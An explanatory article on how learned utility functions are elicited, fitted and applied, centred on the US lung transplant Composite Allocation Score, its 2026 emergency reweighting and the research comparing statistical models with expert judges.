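# Learned utility functions in decision support: whose preferences they encode and who answers for the decisions

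## How a utility function is learned and used in a decision

A learned utility function scores each option by how desirable it is. Analysts fit its trade-offs to people's choices or to their answers to questions. Public bodies and companies use these functions for decisions that experts used to make case by case. One has ranked candidates for donor lungs in the United States since 2023, and companies that build language models use another to train them. The ideas come from economics and philosophy and are much older than either use.

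### Preferences, utilities and weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, so a preference always belongs to somebody. "Anna prefers X to Y" is a different claim from "X is better than Y", which may be true or false whatever Anna thinks.

A utility is a number that represents preferences. If Anna prefers X to Y, her utility function U must give X the higher number. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but it now represents what Anna would rather have, whatever her reasons. Her preferences can be represented this way only if she can compare any two options and her preferences do not run in a circle, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

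Most options have several features that matter. An attribute is one feature on which the options receive scores, such as medical urgency or travel distance. A weight is the number that says how much an attribute counts, given the range over which analysts measure it. The usual way to put the two together is the additive form:

U(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

Here x is an option, x1 to xn are its scores on the n attributes, and w1 to wn are the weights. *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, scales each attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, with weights that sum to 1.

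Adding attribute scores is legitimate only under a condition, which the philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains with a search for a flat. When the searcher scores location, size and rent, a small central flat comes out two points behind a larger suburban one. If the searcher also gives points for a short commute and for getting up later, the central flat wins by two, because location now counts three times. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, with at least three attributes, the additive form works only if how a person ranks options doesn't depend on the levels of the attributes those options share. A plane ticket and a hotel booking for the same trip break the condition, since each is worth little without the other.

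### Predictions and utilities

Suppose that a donor heart could go to either of two patients. One is 100 miles away and has a 75 per cent chance of surviving the year after the transplant; the other is 700 miles away and has an 85 per cent chance. These percentages are predictions, and hospitals can eventually check the accuracy of such predictions against their records. How many extra miles to accept for a ten-point gain in survival is a matter of utility, which outcome records can't settle. Someone who would accept 100 extra miles for each point would send the heart to the distant patient, while someone who would accept only 30 would keep it nearby, even if both fully trusted the same forecast. Choosing between the patients therefore requires both the trade-off and the predicted survival chances.

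In the additive form, predictions typically enter through the x's and values through the w's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates predictions from values in a simulation of 500 emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. It defines the utility of giving a patient a resource as a severity weight multiplied by the predicted reduction in that patient's risk. A better predictive model would improve the estimate of risk reduction without changing the severity weight.

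A single score makes the mixture of forecasts and value judgements harder to see. The score that ranked American lung transplant candidates from 2005 to 2023 combined two survival forecasts, counting survival on the waiting list twice as heavily as survival after transplant (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*). The forecasts came from patient data, but the two-to-one weighting is a value judgement.

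People who decline to state such a judgement still make one. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.4*, give the example of strengthening schools against earthquakes. Engineers can compute the chance that a building will collapse with students inside, but deciding whether to pay for repairs means trading money against children's lives. Many officials are reluctant to make this trade-off openly, and Poole and Mackworth say they then tend to undervalue the children.

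### Choosing attributes and collecting preferences

To build and use a learned utility function, someone has to choose the attributes, collect preferences, fit the function, combine different people's preferences and apply the result. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course materials, argues that each technical choice in this process is also a choice about whose preferences matter. A study of heart transplants shows who makes these choices in practice.

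Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, chose six attributes with the help of clinical experts: the life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a heart within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the miles a heart travels. Surveys on organ allocation have commonly asked which patient, or which feature of a patient, should come first. The researchers instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, reasoning that people should state the ends and leave the means to a computer. Respondents could express preferences only about the listed attributes, so those who thought that time already spent waiting should count had no way to say so.

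The next step is elicitation, which means asking people questions to learn their preferences. One screen in the heart study offered a choice between two imaginary systems. The second gave more life years per donor (10.4 against 9.7) and better survival on the waiting list, but it gave transplants to a smaller share of socio-economically disadvantaged patients (57 per cent against 63 per cent). Respondents could pick either system or mark the pair as too close to call. Answers to hypothetical questions like this are called stated preferences. The researchers chose whom to ask, and 26 people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each.

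Revealed preferences are preferences that an analyst infers from past decisions. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) used 6,466 lists from 2018 that ranked candidates for adult donor lungs, and found the weights that most closely reproduced the rankings. A computer program had produced the lists by applying written rules, so the weights describe a policy rather than the wishes of any doctor or patient. Even when people make the choices themselves, their circumstances affect what they do. The Stanford materials compare a professor who writes 800-word reviews of conference papers with an overworked postdoctoral researcher who writes 400 words at midnight. An analyst who treats the length of a review as a sign of care will mistake the professor's extra time for a preference.

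### Fitting the function

Fitting means finding the weights that agree with the answers. Suppose a heart transplant has two attributes. The chance of surviving a year is scored from 0 at 50 per cent to 1 at 90 per cent, and the distance the heart travels is scored from 0 at 1,000 miles to 1 at 0 miles. Let w be the weight on survival and 1 − w the weight on distance. At first, w could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A respondent then makes three choices.

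| Option A | Option B | Choice | What A gains and loses in score | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% survival, 700 miles | 60% survival, 200 miles | A | +0.5 survival, −0.5 distance | w is above 0.5 |
| 70% survival, 900 miles | 62% survival, 100 miles | B | +0.2 survival, −0.8 distance | w is below 0.8 |
| 78% survival, 850 miles | 64% survival, 200 miles | A | +0.35 survival, −0.65 distance | w is above 0.65 |

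In the first row, choosing A means that 0.5w is larger than 0.5(1 − w), so w must be above 0.5. After the third answer, w must lie between 0.65 and 0.8. This means that the most extra distance this person would send a heart for one more percentage point of survival is between 46 and 100 miles. That range is enough to settle some new cases. If an offer adds ten points of survival for 300 more miles, the heart travels 30 extra miles per point, and every remaining weight favours the offer. At 700 more miles, the rate is 70 miles per point, and the three answers don't settle the choice. A good fourth question would test a rate between 46 and 100 miles per point. Zilberstein and colleagues used the same idea in six dimensions, with each answer ruling out some of the possible weights.

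Real answers do not always fit together. The same person might refuse 40 miles a point on a tired afternoon, and then no value of w would agree with all four choices. Analysts therefore often treat choices as a matter of probability. In the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(x) − U(y)))

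When the two utilities are equal, the probability of choosing either option is one half. A difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the option with higher utility to about 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 95 per cent, so under the model people choose the lower-utility option mostly when the utilities are close. The analyst picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Because the formula uses only differences, adding the same amount to every option's utility changes nothing, and the analyst cannot identify a true zero from the data. The weights also no longer necessarily sum to 1, because their overall size reflects how consistently the person chose, so the analyst must rescale them before reading them as shares.

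The analyst chooses the model of human preference, and two analysts who choose differently could learn different utility functions from identical answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour in a simple simulated world. The answers fit better with the assumption that people favour the stretch whose decisions were closer to the best possible than with the standard assumption that they favour the stretch that earns more reward along the way. Reward functions fitted using the better assumption also produced behaviour closer to what people wanted.

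### What a weight measures

The respondent in the example ends up with a weight on survival of about 0.73, the middle of the interval, and a weight on distance of about 0.27. Suppose now that every available heart lies within 200 miles, and the analyst rescales distance to run from 200 miles to 0. The respondent's preferences are unchanged, and one point of survival is still worth about 66 miles. But the whole range of distance is now worth a fifth of what it was, so its weight falls from 0.27 to 0.07. A weight can therefore be interpreted only alongside the range of its attribute, here 200 miles. The British government's guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of choosing a family car. Safety may matter most to the buyers, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about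 equally safe. The guidance recommends asking which attribute's swing from worst to best matters most, giving that swing 100 points and judging the others against it. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observed that many analysts skip this step and set weights by importance alone. Raw coefficients can mislead in the same way. Stewart and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.040 for each point of medical priority and 0.007 for each nautical mile. But priority varied by less than 100 points and distance by more than 4,400 miles, so distance could move a candidate's total by 30.9 and priority by 3.8.

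### Combining people and applying the result

Fitting gives one set of weights per person, but an institution usually needs one set for everybody. In the heart study, the researchers averaged the individual weights, which is one of many ways to combine them. The mean weights were 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance. Individuals disagreed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for survival on the waiting list.

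To apply the function, Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximize it, and ran the policy in a simulation based on American records from April to December 2019. The existing rules scored 0.308, the new policy 0.441, and a policy with perfect foresight 0.466. Life years gained per donor rose from 4.5 to 10.1, but the average distance a heart travelled also rose, from 610 miles to 731. The gain in life years is large by most standards, but the overall score is based on the averaged preferences of the same 26 people, and a group that cared more about distance would have rated the improvement lower. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the American allocation rules, would have to decide separately whether to adopt such a policy.

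Developers use the same construction to train language models. They show people two responses to one prompt, record which response people prefer, and fit a reward model, which is a utility function over responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses the logistic formula above. In one of its examples, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The preferred response names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The comparison does not show whether the person valued the correct name or the caution. No one lists attributes beforehand, and the reward model uses features inside a language model, often several thousand of them, instead of six named goals. Developers have since added comparisons made by AI systems and rewards that a program can verify.

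### Three ways to use the function

The same fitted function can be used to advise an expert, to rank cases by default, or to decide them. In practice, these uses differ in what happens when nobody intervenes.

An advisory score has no effect until a person acts on it. Under the guidance in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, officials may use weighted scores to narrow a long list of policy options, and should check whether the ranking changes under other weights. For the shortlist, they must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis instead.

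Under ranking by default, the order takes effect unless somebody objects. When donor lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the candidates, and the lungs are offered first to the candidate at the top of the list. If the patient or the transplant team declines, the offer passes to the next candidate. Doctors can refuse an offer, but they consider offers one at a time and do not set the order.

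A utility function determines the result when no person reviews its score before it takes effect. Reward models are used this way in training language models. The score of each response adjusts the language model directly, and people affect the outcome only through the comparisons they made earlier and the developers' choices about how to use them.

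## The score that ranks lung transplant candidates in the United States

Since March 2023, a single number, the Composite Allocation Score, has determined the order in which American patients are offered donor lungs. The Lung Transplantation Committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) proposes changes to the score, and the network's Board of Directors adopts or rejects them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. The weights in the score were based on a statistical analysis of the previous rules, an online exercise with 196 participants and the committee's judgement. They changed again in May 2026, after the Board made an emergency decision against the committee's advice.

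### The old rules expressed as weights

Before 2023, the ranking used classes instead of a sum of points. Circles around the donor hospital at 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 nautical miles formed six zones. For lungs from an adult donor, candidates were sorted into 36 classes by zone, age group and blood type. Within a class, patients were ranked by their lung allocation score, a number from 0 to 100 for medical priority, but no score could move a patient ahead of someone in a higher class. Stewart and colleagues describe a candidate with a score of 90, and so probably close to death, whose hospital is 251 miles from the donor. A candidate with a score of 30 inside the 250-mile circle would get the offer first.

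The OPTN wanted to replace the classes with points, and it hired the research firm RTI International to work out what weights the existing rules implied. The analysts treated each ranking as a series of choices, as if somebody had picked the first candidate from the whole list, then the second from those who remained, and so on to the bottom. For the 6,466 adult-donor lists from 2018, which had 402 candidates on average, the fitted score was:

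score = 0.040 × medical priority − 0.007 × distance ± 1.008 for blood type − 1.601 if the candidate is under 12

The blood type term is positive when the candidate has the same type as the donor and negative otherwise. An adult with the donor's blood type and a medical priority of 50 who is 200 miles away scores 1.608. Another adult with that blood type, who has a priority of 90 and is 251 miles away, scores 2.851. The old rules put the first patient ahead, but the fitted score reverses the order. Under the fitted score, 25 points of medical priority count as much as 143 nautical miles of distance.

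On most lists the fitted score came close to the real order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Much of the mismatch comes from the zones. Under the old rules, distance had no effect inside a zone but overrode medical priority at the boundary, whereas the fitted score deducts the same 0.007 for every mile. No committee chose that rate, which is an average of the two extremes. Stewart and colleagues warn that the value judgements they recovered may not be the ones policymakers intended.

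Over the ranges in the data, distance could change a candidate's score by 30.9, medical priority by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore made up 81 per cent of their sum, the figure that Alcorn (2020) presented to the Lung Committee in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*.

The 81 per cent depends on a range of 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, the upper end being roughly the distance from Boston to Honolulu. Alcorn acknowledged in a footnote that such a journey might be infeasible. He added that the share would be far lower over less extreme distances, though still the largest of any factor. The published coefficients support his claim that the share would fall, but over a short enough range it is no longer the largest.

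| Range of distances (nautical miles) | Distance | Medical priority | Blood type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4,415 | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 48% | 27% | 14% | 11% |
| 0 to 500 | 32% | 35% | 18% | 15% |

Only the first row uses the range in the data. The other two are new calculations from the same coefficients, and neither Stewart and colleagues nor Alcorn published them. Over 500 miles, distance can move the score by 3.5 out of a total of 10.966, or about 32 per cent, slightly less than medical priority can. The two are equal at about 550 miles. The trade-off between miles and medical priority is the same in every row. Much of the 81 per cent figure came from journeys that surgeons might never attempt, so anyone who took it at face value would have thought that almost any new policy drastically reduced the role of distance.

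The analysis gave the OPTN committee a baseline to compare new proposals against and a fallback policy in case the transplant community could not agree on anything more ambitious.

### The community exercise of 2020

While the analysts studied the old rules, the OPTN also asked people what should count in a new score. In late summer 2020 it put an exercise on its website and presented it at 11 regional meetings and nine committee meetings. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed. Participants compared two attributes at a time, chose the more important one, and rated the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method then calculates the weights whose ratios come closest to those ratings. If someone rates A three times as important as each of B and C, and rates B and C as equal, the weights are 60, 20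 and 20 per cent.

There were six attributes: medical urgency, survival after transplant, biological traits that make a donor hard to find, age under 18, having been a living organ donor, and placement efficiency, which covers the cost and difficulty of moving lungs over a distance. Unlike the heart survey, the lung exercise attached no numbers to the attributes. It asked participants how important each one should be, while the committee worked separately on the rating scales that would convert a distance or a survival forecast into points. Participants therefore weighed placement efficiency when the committee had not yet settled how many points a candidate would lose if the lungs had to travel a hundred miles.

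Most of the 196 participants were transplant hospital professionals (44 per cent) or patients (31 per cent). Patients made up a larger share than they usually do when the OPTN asks for comments. Participants compared six attributes in fifteen pairs and took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per judgement. Alcorn told the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and that members should read the written comments alongside the ratings.

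The existing score gives urgency, measured by survival on the waiting list, twice the weight of survival after transplant. All the groups wanted survival after transplant to count for more, but they disagreed about how much more. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the existing score, giving 56 per cent of the weight to urgency and 44 per cent to survival after transplant. The general public nearly reversed the existing weighting, with 36 per cent for urgency and 64 per cent for survival after transplant. Some participants objected to the question. One wrote that the choice should not be either-or, because what matters is how much longer a patient lives with a transplant than without one. Others thought that one year, the period in the question, was too short to judge a transplant.

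Hospital professionals were the only group to rank medical urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

Alcorn reported the overall weights in two ways. The pooled version counted every participant equally, which tilted it towards the hospital professionals because they were so numerous. The other version gave each of six groups equal weight, which favoured members of the smaller groups. Hospital professionals and patients made up three-quarters of the participants but received one-third of the weight, while the other four groups, about 49 people in total, received two-thirds. On average, a member of those four groups counted about six times as much as a hospital professional or a patient.

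### The weights adopted in 2023

The committee now had the weights implied by the old rules, the community's answers and its own members' answers to the same exercise. It also had to satisfy the National Organ Transplant Act and the federal regulation that governs organ allocation. The plan was to choose priorities with all this in mind, simulate their effects and write the policy. The table compares the baseline and the community's answers with the resulting weights. Alcorn's figures, in the first two columns of numbers, are rounded.

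| Attribute | 2018 rules, as fitted | Community, groups equal | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological traits | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Prior living donor | none | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

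The 2023 weights do not match any earlier set of answers. Placement efficiency gets 10 per cent, as the community wanted, but prior living donors get less than half the weight the community wanted for them. In the exercise, the committee's own members gave 27 per cent to urgency and 10 per cent to survival after transplant, but the two have equal weight in the adopted score. The Composite Allocation Score is a learned utility function in the sense that people's stated preferences shaped its trade-offs, but a committee and a Board settled the final weights without using a formula to derive them from those preferences.

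The score is additive, with weights that total 100 points. Waiting-list survival is forecast over one year, and survival after transplant is now forecast over five years instead of the one year used in the old score. The 15 points for biology are for blood type, height, and antibodies that would attack many donors' organs. Every candidate receives a new score for each offer because the distance to the donor differs each time.

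In 2023, 25 of the score's 100 points were reserved for children and prior organ donors, so an adult who had never donated an organ could score at most 75. Placement efficiency, which depends on distance, accounted for 10 of those 75 points, or 13 per cent. When two such adults compete for the same lungs, 13 per cent is a better guide to the importance of distance than the official 10 per cent.

The score went into use on March 9, 2023. Jiang, Alderete and colleagues (2026) compare patients from before and after that date who needed lungs and another organ.

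### Blood type O

A person with blood type O can generally receive only type O organs, but type O organs can go to people of any blood type. The old classes partly offset this imbalance by ranking candidates with the donor's own blood type ahead of those with a different but compatible type within each zone and age group. Type O lungs therefore went first to nearby type O patients. The new score dropped this rule and instead gave candidates more points if their blood type was compatible with fewer donors. If type O patients get too few points, patients with types A, B and AB can outrank them for type O lungs while keeping access to lungs of their own types.

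The simulations behind the original points contained an error, so the score launched with too little protection for type O candidates. The OPTN corrected the points on September 27, 2023, a little over six months later. The disadvantage came from a mistaken forecast, not from a decision that patients with type O blood should matter less, and the stated weights did not show it.

The correction did not end the problem. The Lung Committee met on October 14, 2025, to prepare a plan for the Board on access to transplants for type O candidates (OPTN, 2025). Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report that transplant rates have risen since the new score began, but that type O candidates still face a gap. Hartwig chaired the committee, so this assessment comes from someone who helped run the policy.

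### The Board overrides its committee

Two days after that meeting, the committee was due to present its plan to the Board. By the end of the month it was working on a different problem, officially called allocation out of sequence. Staff at the procurement organizations, who make the offers, sometimes skip candidates on the computer's list, for instance when they fear that an organ will deteriorate before anyone accepts it. The weights then no longer determine who gets the lungs.

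HRSA reported in October 2025 that a rise in out-of-sequence allocation had coincided with the new lung score. This finding appears in the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the official proposal for the change. "Continuous distribution" is the OPTN's name for ranking by points instead of classes. The network had been preparing to extend it to other organs. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency directed the OPTN to pause that work until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation.

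The suspected link was distance. Because placement efficiency carries only 10 per cent of the weight, the top of a list can contain patients at many distant hospitals, and staff must contact each hospital in turn while the lungs remain unplaced. More weight on distance would move patients at nearby hospitals to the top. At its October 30 meeting, the committee looked at preliminary simulations of such a change and at indirect measures of complexity, such as the number of hospitals contacted and the time taken to place an organ (OPTN, 2025).

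The committee then made four recommendations, according to the OPTN (2025) summary for November 13. It wanted more simulations, a strategy on out-of-sequence offers that covered all organs, progress on earlier measures that had stalled, and a short-term trial of more points for placement efficiency. So the committee did not reject adding those points in principle. But the Board asked for a full policy proposal by November 20, one week later.

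There was little time for modelling. The committee simulated different weights and three alternative scales for converting miles into points, and followed deaths on the waiting list, distance travelled, the number of hospitals near the top of the list and the effects on vulnerable groups. The OPTN (2025) summary of the Board's meeting on November 20 gives the main results:

- Deaths on the waiting list rose when placement efficiency went above 15 per cent, whichever scale the committee used.
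- A weight of 15 per cent with the second of the new scales significantly reduced both the distance travelled and the number of hospitals near the top.
- That combination avoided most of the harm to children and type O candidates, but short candidates, who need small lungs, remained sensitive to the change.

New data also showed that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling for all organs, especially lungs, where it was approaching its level before the 2023 score. The committee therefore unanimously opposed a change. It resolved to "make no change to lung placement efficiency at this time" while it monitored the trend and looked for the causes, according to the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation's comment on the proposal (ISHLT, 2026).

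The committee also voted on what the Board should do if it insisted on acting at once. Nine members agreed that 15 per cent with the second scale would be the most responsible option, three abstained and nobody voted against. The committee therefore selected the numbers but advised against using them, so both supporters and opponents of the change can accurately cite its position.

On November 20 the Board declared an emergency and raised the weight to 15 per cent, by 30 votes to 2. Its members had discussed whether the recent fall in out-of-sequence offers would last once close scrutiny ended, and whether a change would help restart work on scores for other organs. The emergency procedure allowed the Board to act before asking for public comment. In February 2026 the network's Executive Committee described the vote as a response to a directive from HRSA, according to the OPTN (2026) summary.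 HRSA had raised the problem and pressed for action, but the Board made the formal decision.

### What the change did to the score

The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026. The OPTN raised placement efficiency from 10 to 15 points and multiplied every other weight by 85/90, which cut weights of 25 points to 23.6 and weights of 20 points to 18.9. It also replaced the two distance scales, one for travel costs and one for other inconveniences, with a single scale based on the nautical miles between the donor hospital and the transplant hospital. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that it recalculated the scores of everyone on the waiting list.

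The proportional cut kept the other attributes' weights the same relative to one another, so waiting-list survival still counts exactly as much as survival after transplant. But all of them now count for less relative to distance. The full range of placement efficiency used to be worth 40 per cent as much as the full range of waiting-list survival (10 points against 25) and is now worth 64 per cent as much (15 against 23.6). For an adult who has never donated an organ, placement efficiency rose from 13 per cent of the available points to nearly 20 per cent. The new scale also matters because it determines how quickly those points fall with distance, so two policies that both give placement efficiency 15 per cent could treat a hospital 400 miles away quite differently.

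### The dispute over the evidence

ISHLT, the professional society, strongly opposed the change, arguing first that the new score had probably not caused the problem. Out-of-sequence offers had also increased for livers after February 2020 and for kidneys after March 2021, when the OPTN began to share those organs over wider areas without adopting a composite score. This is good evidence against blaming the composite score itself, but weaker evidence against the change, because giving nearby hospitals more priority might well help if wider sharing leads staff to skip the list.

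Its second argument is harder to answer. By the time the Board voted, the rate of out-of-sequence allocation for lungs had fallen back to roughly where it was before the 2023 score, without any change in the weights. It is reasonable to worry that the rate might rise again, but that is a better reason to monitor it than to treat it as an emergency. The simulations could not settle the matter either. They used distance and the number of hospitals near the top of the list as proxies for the difficulty of placing lungs, and did not measure how often staff would skip the order. The official proposal lists better compliance as an expected effect but states that the change will not completely end out-of-sequence allocation.

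Patient groups objected to the procedure and to the likely effect on the sickest patients. In a letter of February 24, 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other organizations asked the OPTN why it had moved ahead without clear public communication and despite the committee's unanimous opposition. The foundation later said that it had received an acknowledgement but no answer, and the groups submitted the letter again in April through a formal channel. Many of the patients and relatives who commented repeated the charge that early modelling had predicted more deaths among high-risk candidates. According to the Board's summary, the rise in deaths was due to weights above 15 per cent, so that result does not fully support the charge. But the Board chose a weight at the edge of the range that looked tolerable in the hurried simulations.

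The most specific objection concerned geography. In a comment published with the proposal, fourteen directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington cited an analysis by Valapour and colleagues in the journal *Chest* in May 2026. Valapour and colleagues found that, after statistical adjustment, West Coast hospitals had about 30 per cent fewer donors available than Midwestern hospitals even before the change. When they applied the new weight and scale, availability fell in every region, and the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed hospitals more than doubled. These are modelled effects and not yet counts of patients, but their direction is expected because a coastal hospital has ocean on one side and so has fewer donors within any given distance. Erika Lease, who had helped to write the 2021 analysis of the old rules, was among the signatories.

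Some commenters misunderstood what the score measures. Patricia Wagner, who lives in Iowa and received her lungs in 1999 at a hospital at least four hours' drive away, worried about patients who live far from a major centre. The score uses the distance between the donor's hospital and the transplant hospital, so a patient's home matters only if it affects which transplant hospital they choose. Distance can still put patients at a disadvantage if their only practical choice is a hospital on the West Coast.

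Not every commenter opposed the change. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, first criticized it but partly reversed that view in June. Sinha argued that rewarding extreme urgency may encourage hospitals to list patients when they are already desperately ill and to keep them in that state, and that giving distance more weight would weaken this incentive. On this view, deaths on the waiting list might rise at first, but patients could live longer overall, counting from the start of their disease. The argument is serious and would justify the change on grounds quite different from the government's. However, it is still a hypothesis about how hospitals will behave, and the Board's simulations did not test it.

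### Public comment after the fact

The OPTN opened public comment on May 20, 2026, almost two weeks after the new weights took effect (OPTN 2026). At the June 5 Board meeting, a member asked why no new comments had appeared since May 22. HRSA staff found that a fault in the web page had hidden them and told contractors to fix it. Another member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence offers for each organ, which would help show whether the change was working. The reply was that staff were still developing them (OPTN 2026).

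Shortly before the comment period closed on July 3, the Lung Transplant Foundation said that nearly 350 people had commented through its website, which offered a ready-made letter that took about a minute to send. The number is evidence of organized opposition among patients and families, but not of 350 separate assessments of the policy. ISHLT asked the OPTN to reverse the change, or at least to complete and publish the modelling the committee had requested and invite comments again before making anything permanent.

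The OPTN (2026) agendas for the Board's meetings on July 16 and August 20 had no item on the lung score, although the Board was due to discuss a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers on August 20. Under the resolution of November 2025, the emergency change expires in May 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it after considering the comments.

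## What changes when a fitted function replaces an expert's judgement

ISHLT wanted the old lung weights back, but it did not ask for doctors to rank candidates case by case. Written rules have ordered organ waiting lists for decades. In many other fields, a professional still reads the file and reaches a verdict that mixes several kinds of judgement. To choose which of two patients gets a heart, a surgeon estimates how long each would live with it and decides how much extra survival would justify passing over the one more likely to die waiting. The surgeon may also notice an exception, such as a new infection that is not yet in the file.

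A learned utility function replaces the expert's judgement about trade-offs. A forecasting model can replace the expert's estimates, but the expert still handles exceptions unless someone has already included them as attributes. The well-known research showing that formulas outperform experts is almost all about estimates, so it supports using utility functions less directly than it might seem.

### Experiments with models of judges

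In the 1960s psychologists began to test whether a formula could stand in for the expert it came from. They recorded an expert's judgements, fitted weights to them and let the weighted sum judge the cases instead. Goldberg did this for 29 clinical psychologists in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' results on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

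Twenty-five of the 29 models agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. The gain was small, with the average correlation with the diagnosis rising from 0.28 to 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons. A simple statistical formula from Goldberg's earlier work reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

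In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, how much of this success came from the experts' own weights. One example was his 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, which compared the admissions committee's ratings with the ratings teachers later gave the same students. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only whether each attribute counted for or against. The table gives each method's correlation with the true answer.

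| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, 80 Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, 41 Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
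| Values of ellipses, a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges in every task, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than both. The committee's 0.19 is unreliable because the rating scale kept changing and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, but the pattern across the table is harder to dismiss. Most of the benefit came from applying a reasonable set of weights consistently, and little came from the experts' own weights. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) found the same in hiring, where consistently applied random weights outperformed expert judgement in three datasets covering 847 people.

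Reviews of many studies mostly find that formulas predict more accurately than experts, though the size of the gain varies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) found statistical methods about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. That comparison included formulas fitted directly to outcomes, which have an advantage over those that imitate an expert. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) examined models that imitate experts, using 259 tasks from 78 papers. The experts' judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, compared with 0.64 for the models.

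*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which the judges could learn from feedback, since professionals rarely get any. Models did better than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and in medicine it was zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the medical gain rose to 0.35, so the answer for medicine depends heavily on whether one trusts the correction. Without it, a hospital has little reason to expect a model of an experienced doctor to forecast much better than the doctor.

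### Why a model can beat the person it imitates

Experts do not apply their own weights steadily. Boredom, fatigue and distraction can lead a psychologist to rate the same profile differently on different days. A model keeps the weights and removes the variation. It also loses anything true that the psychologist noticed and a weighted sum cannot express, so it does better only if the first effect is larger than the second. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two:

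accuracy of the judge = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

accuracy of the model = G × R

R, G, S and C are all correlations. R measures how well the best weights predict the outcome, and G measures how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with that best prediction. S measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's weighted sum. C is positive when the judge's departures from that sum track part of the outcome that the best weights miss.

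For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist lost 0.07 of that by departing from the weights and regained about 0.05 because some of the departures were right. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions and saw signs of a similar weakness, as the judges appeared to treat noise as information.

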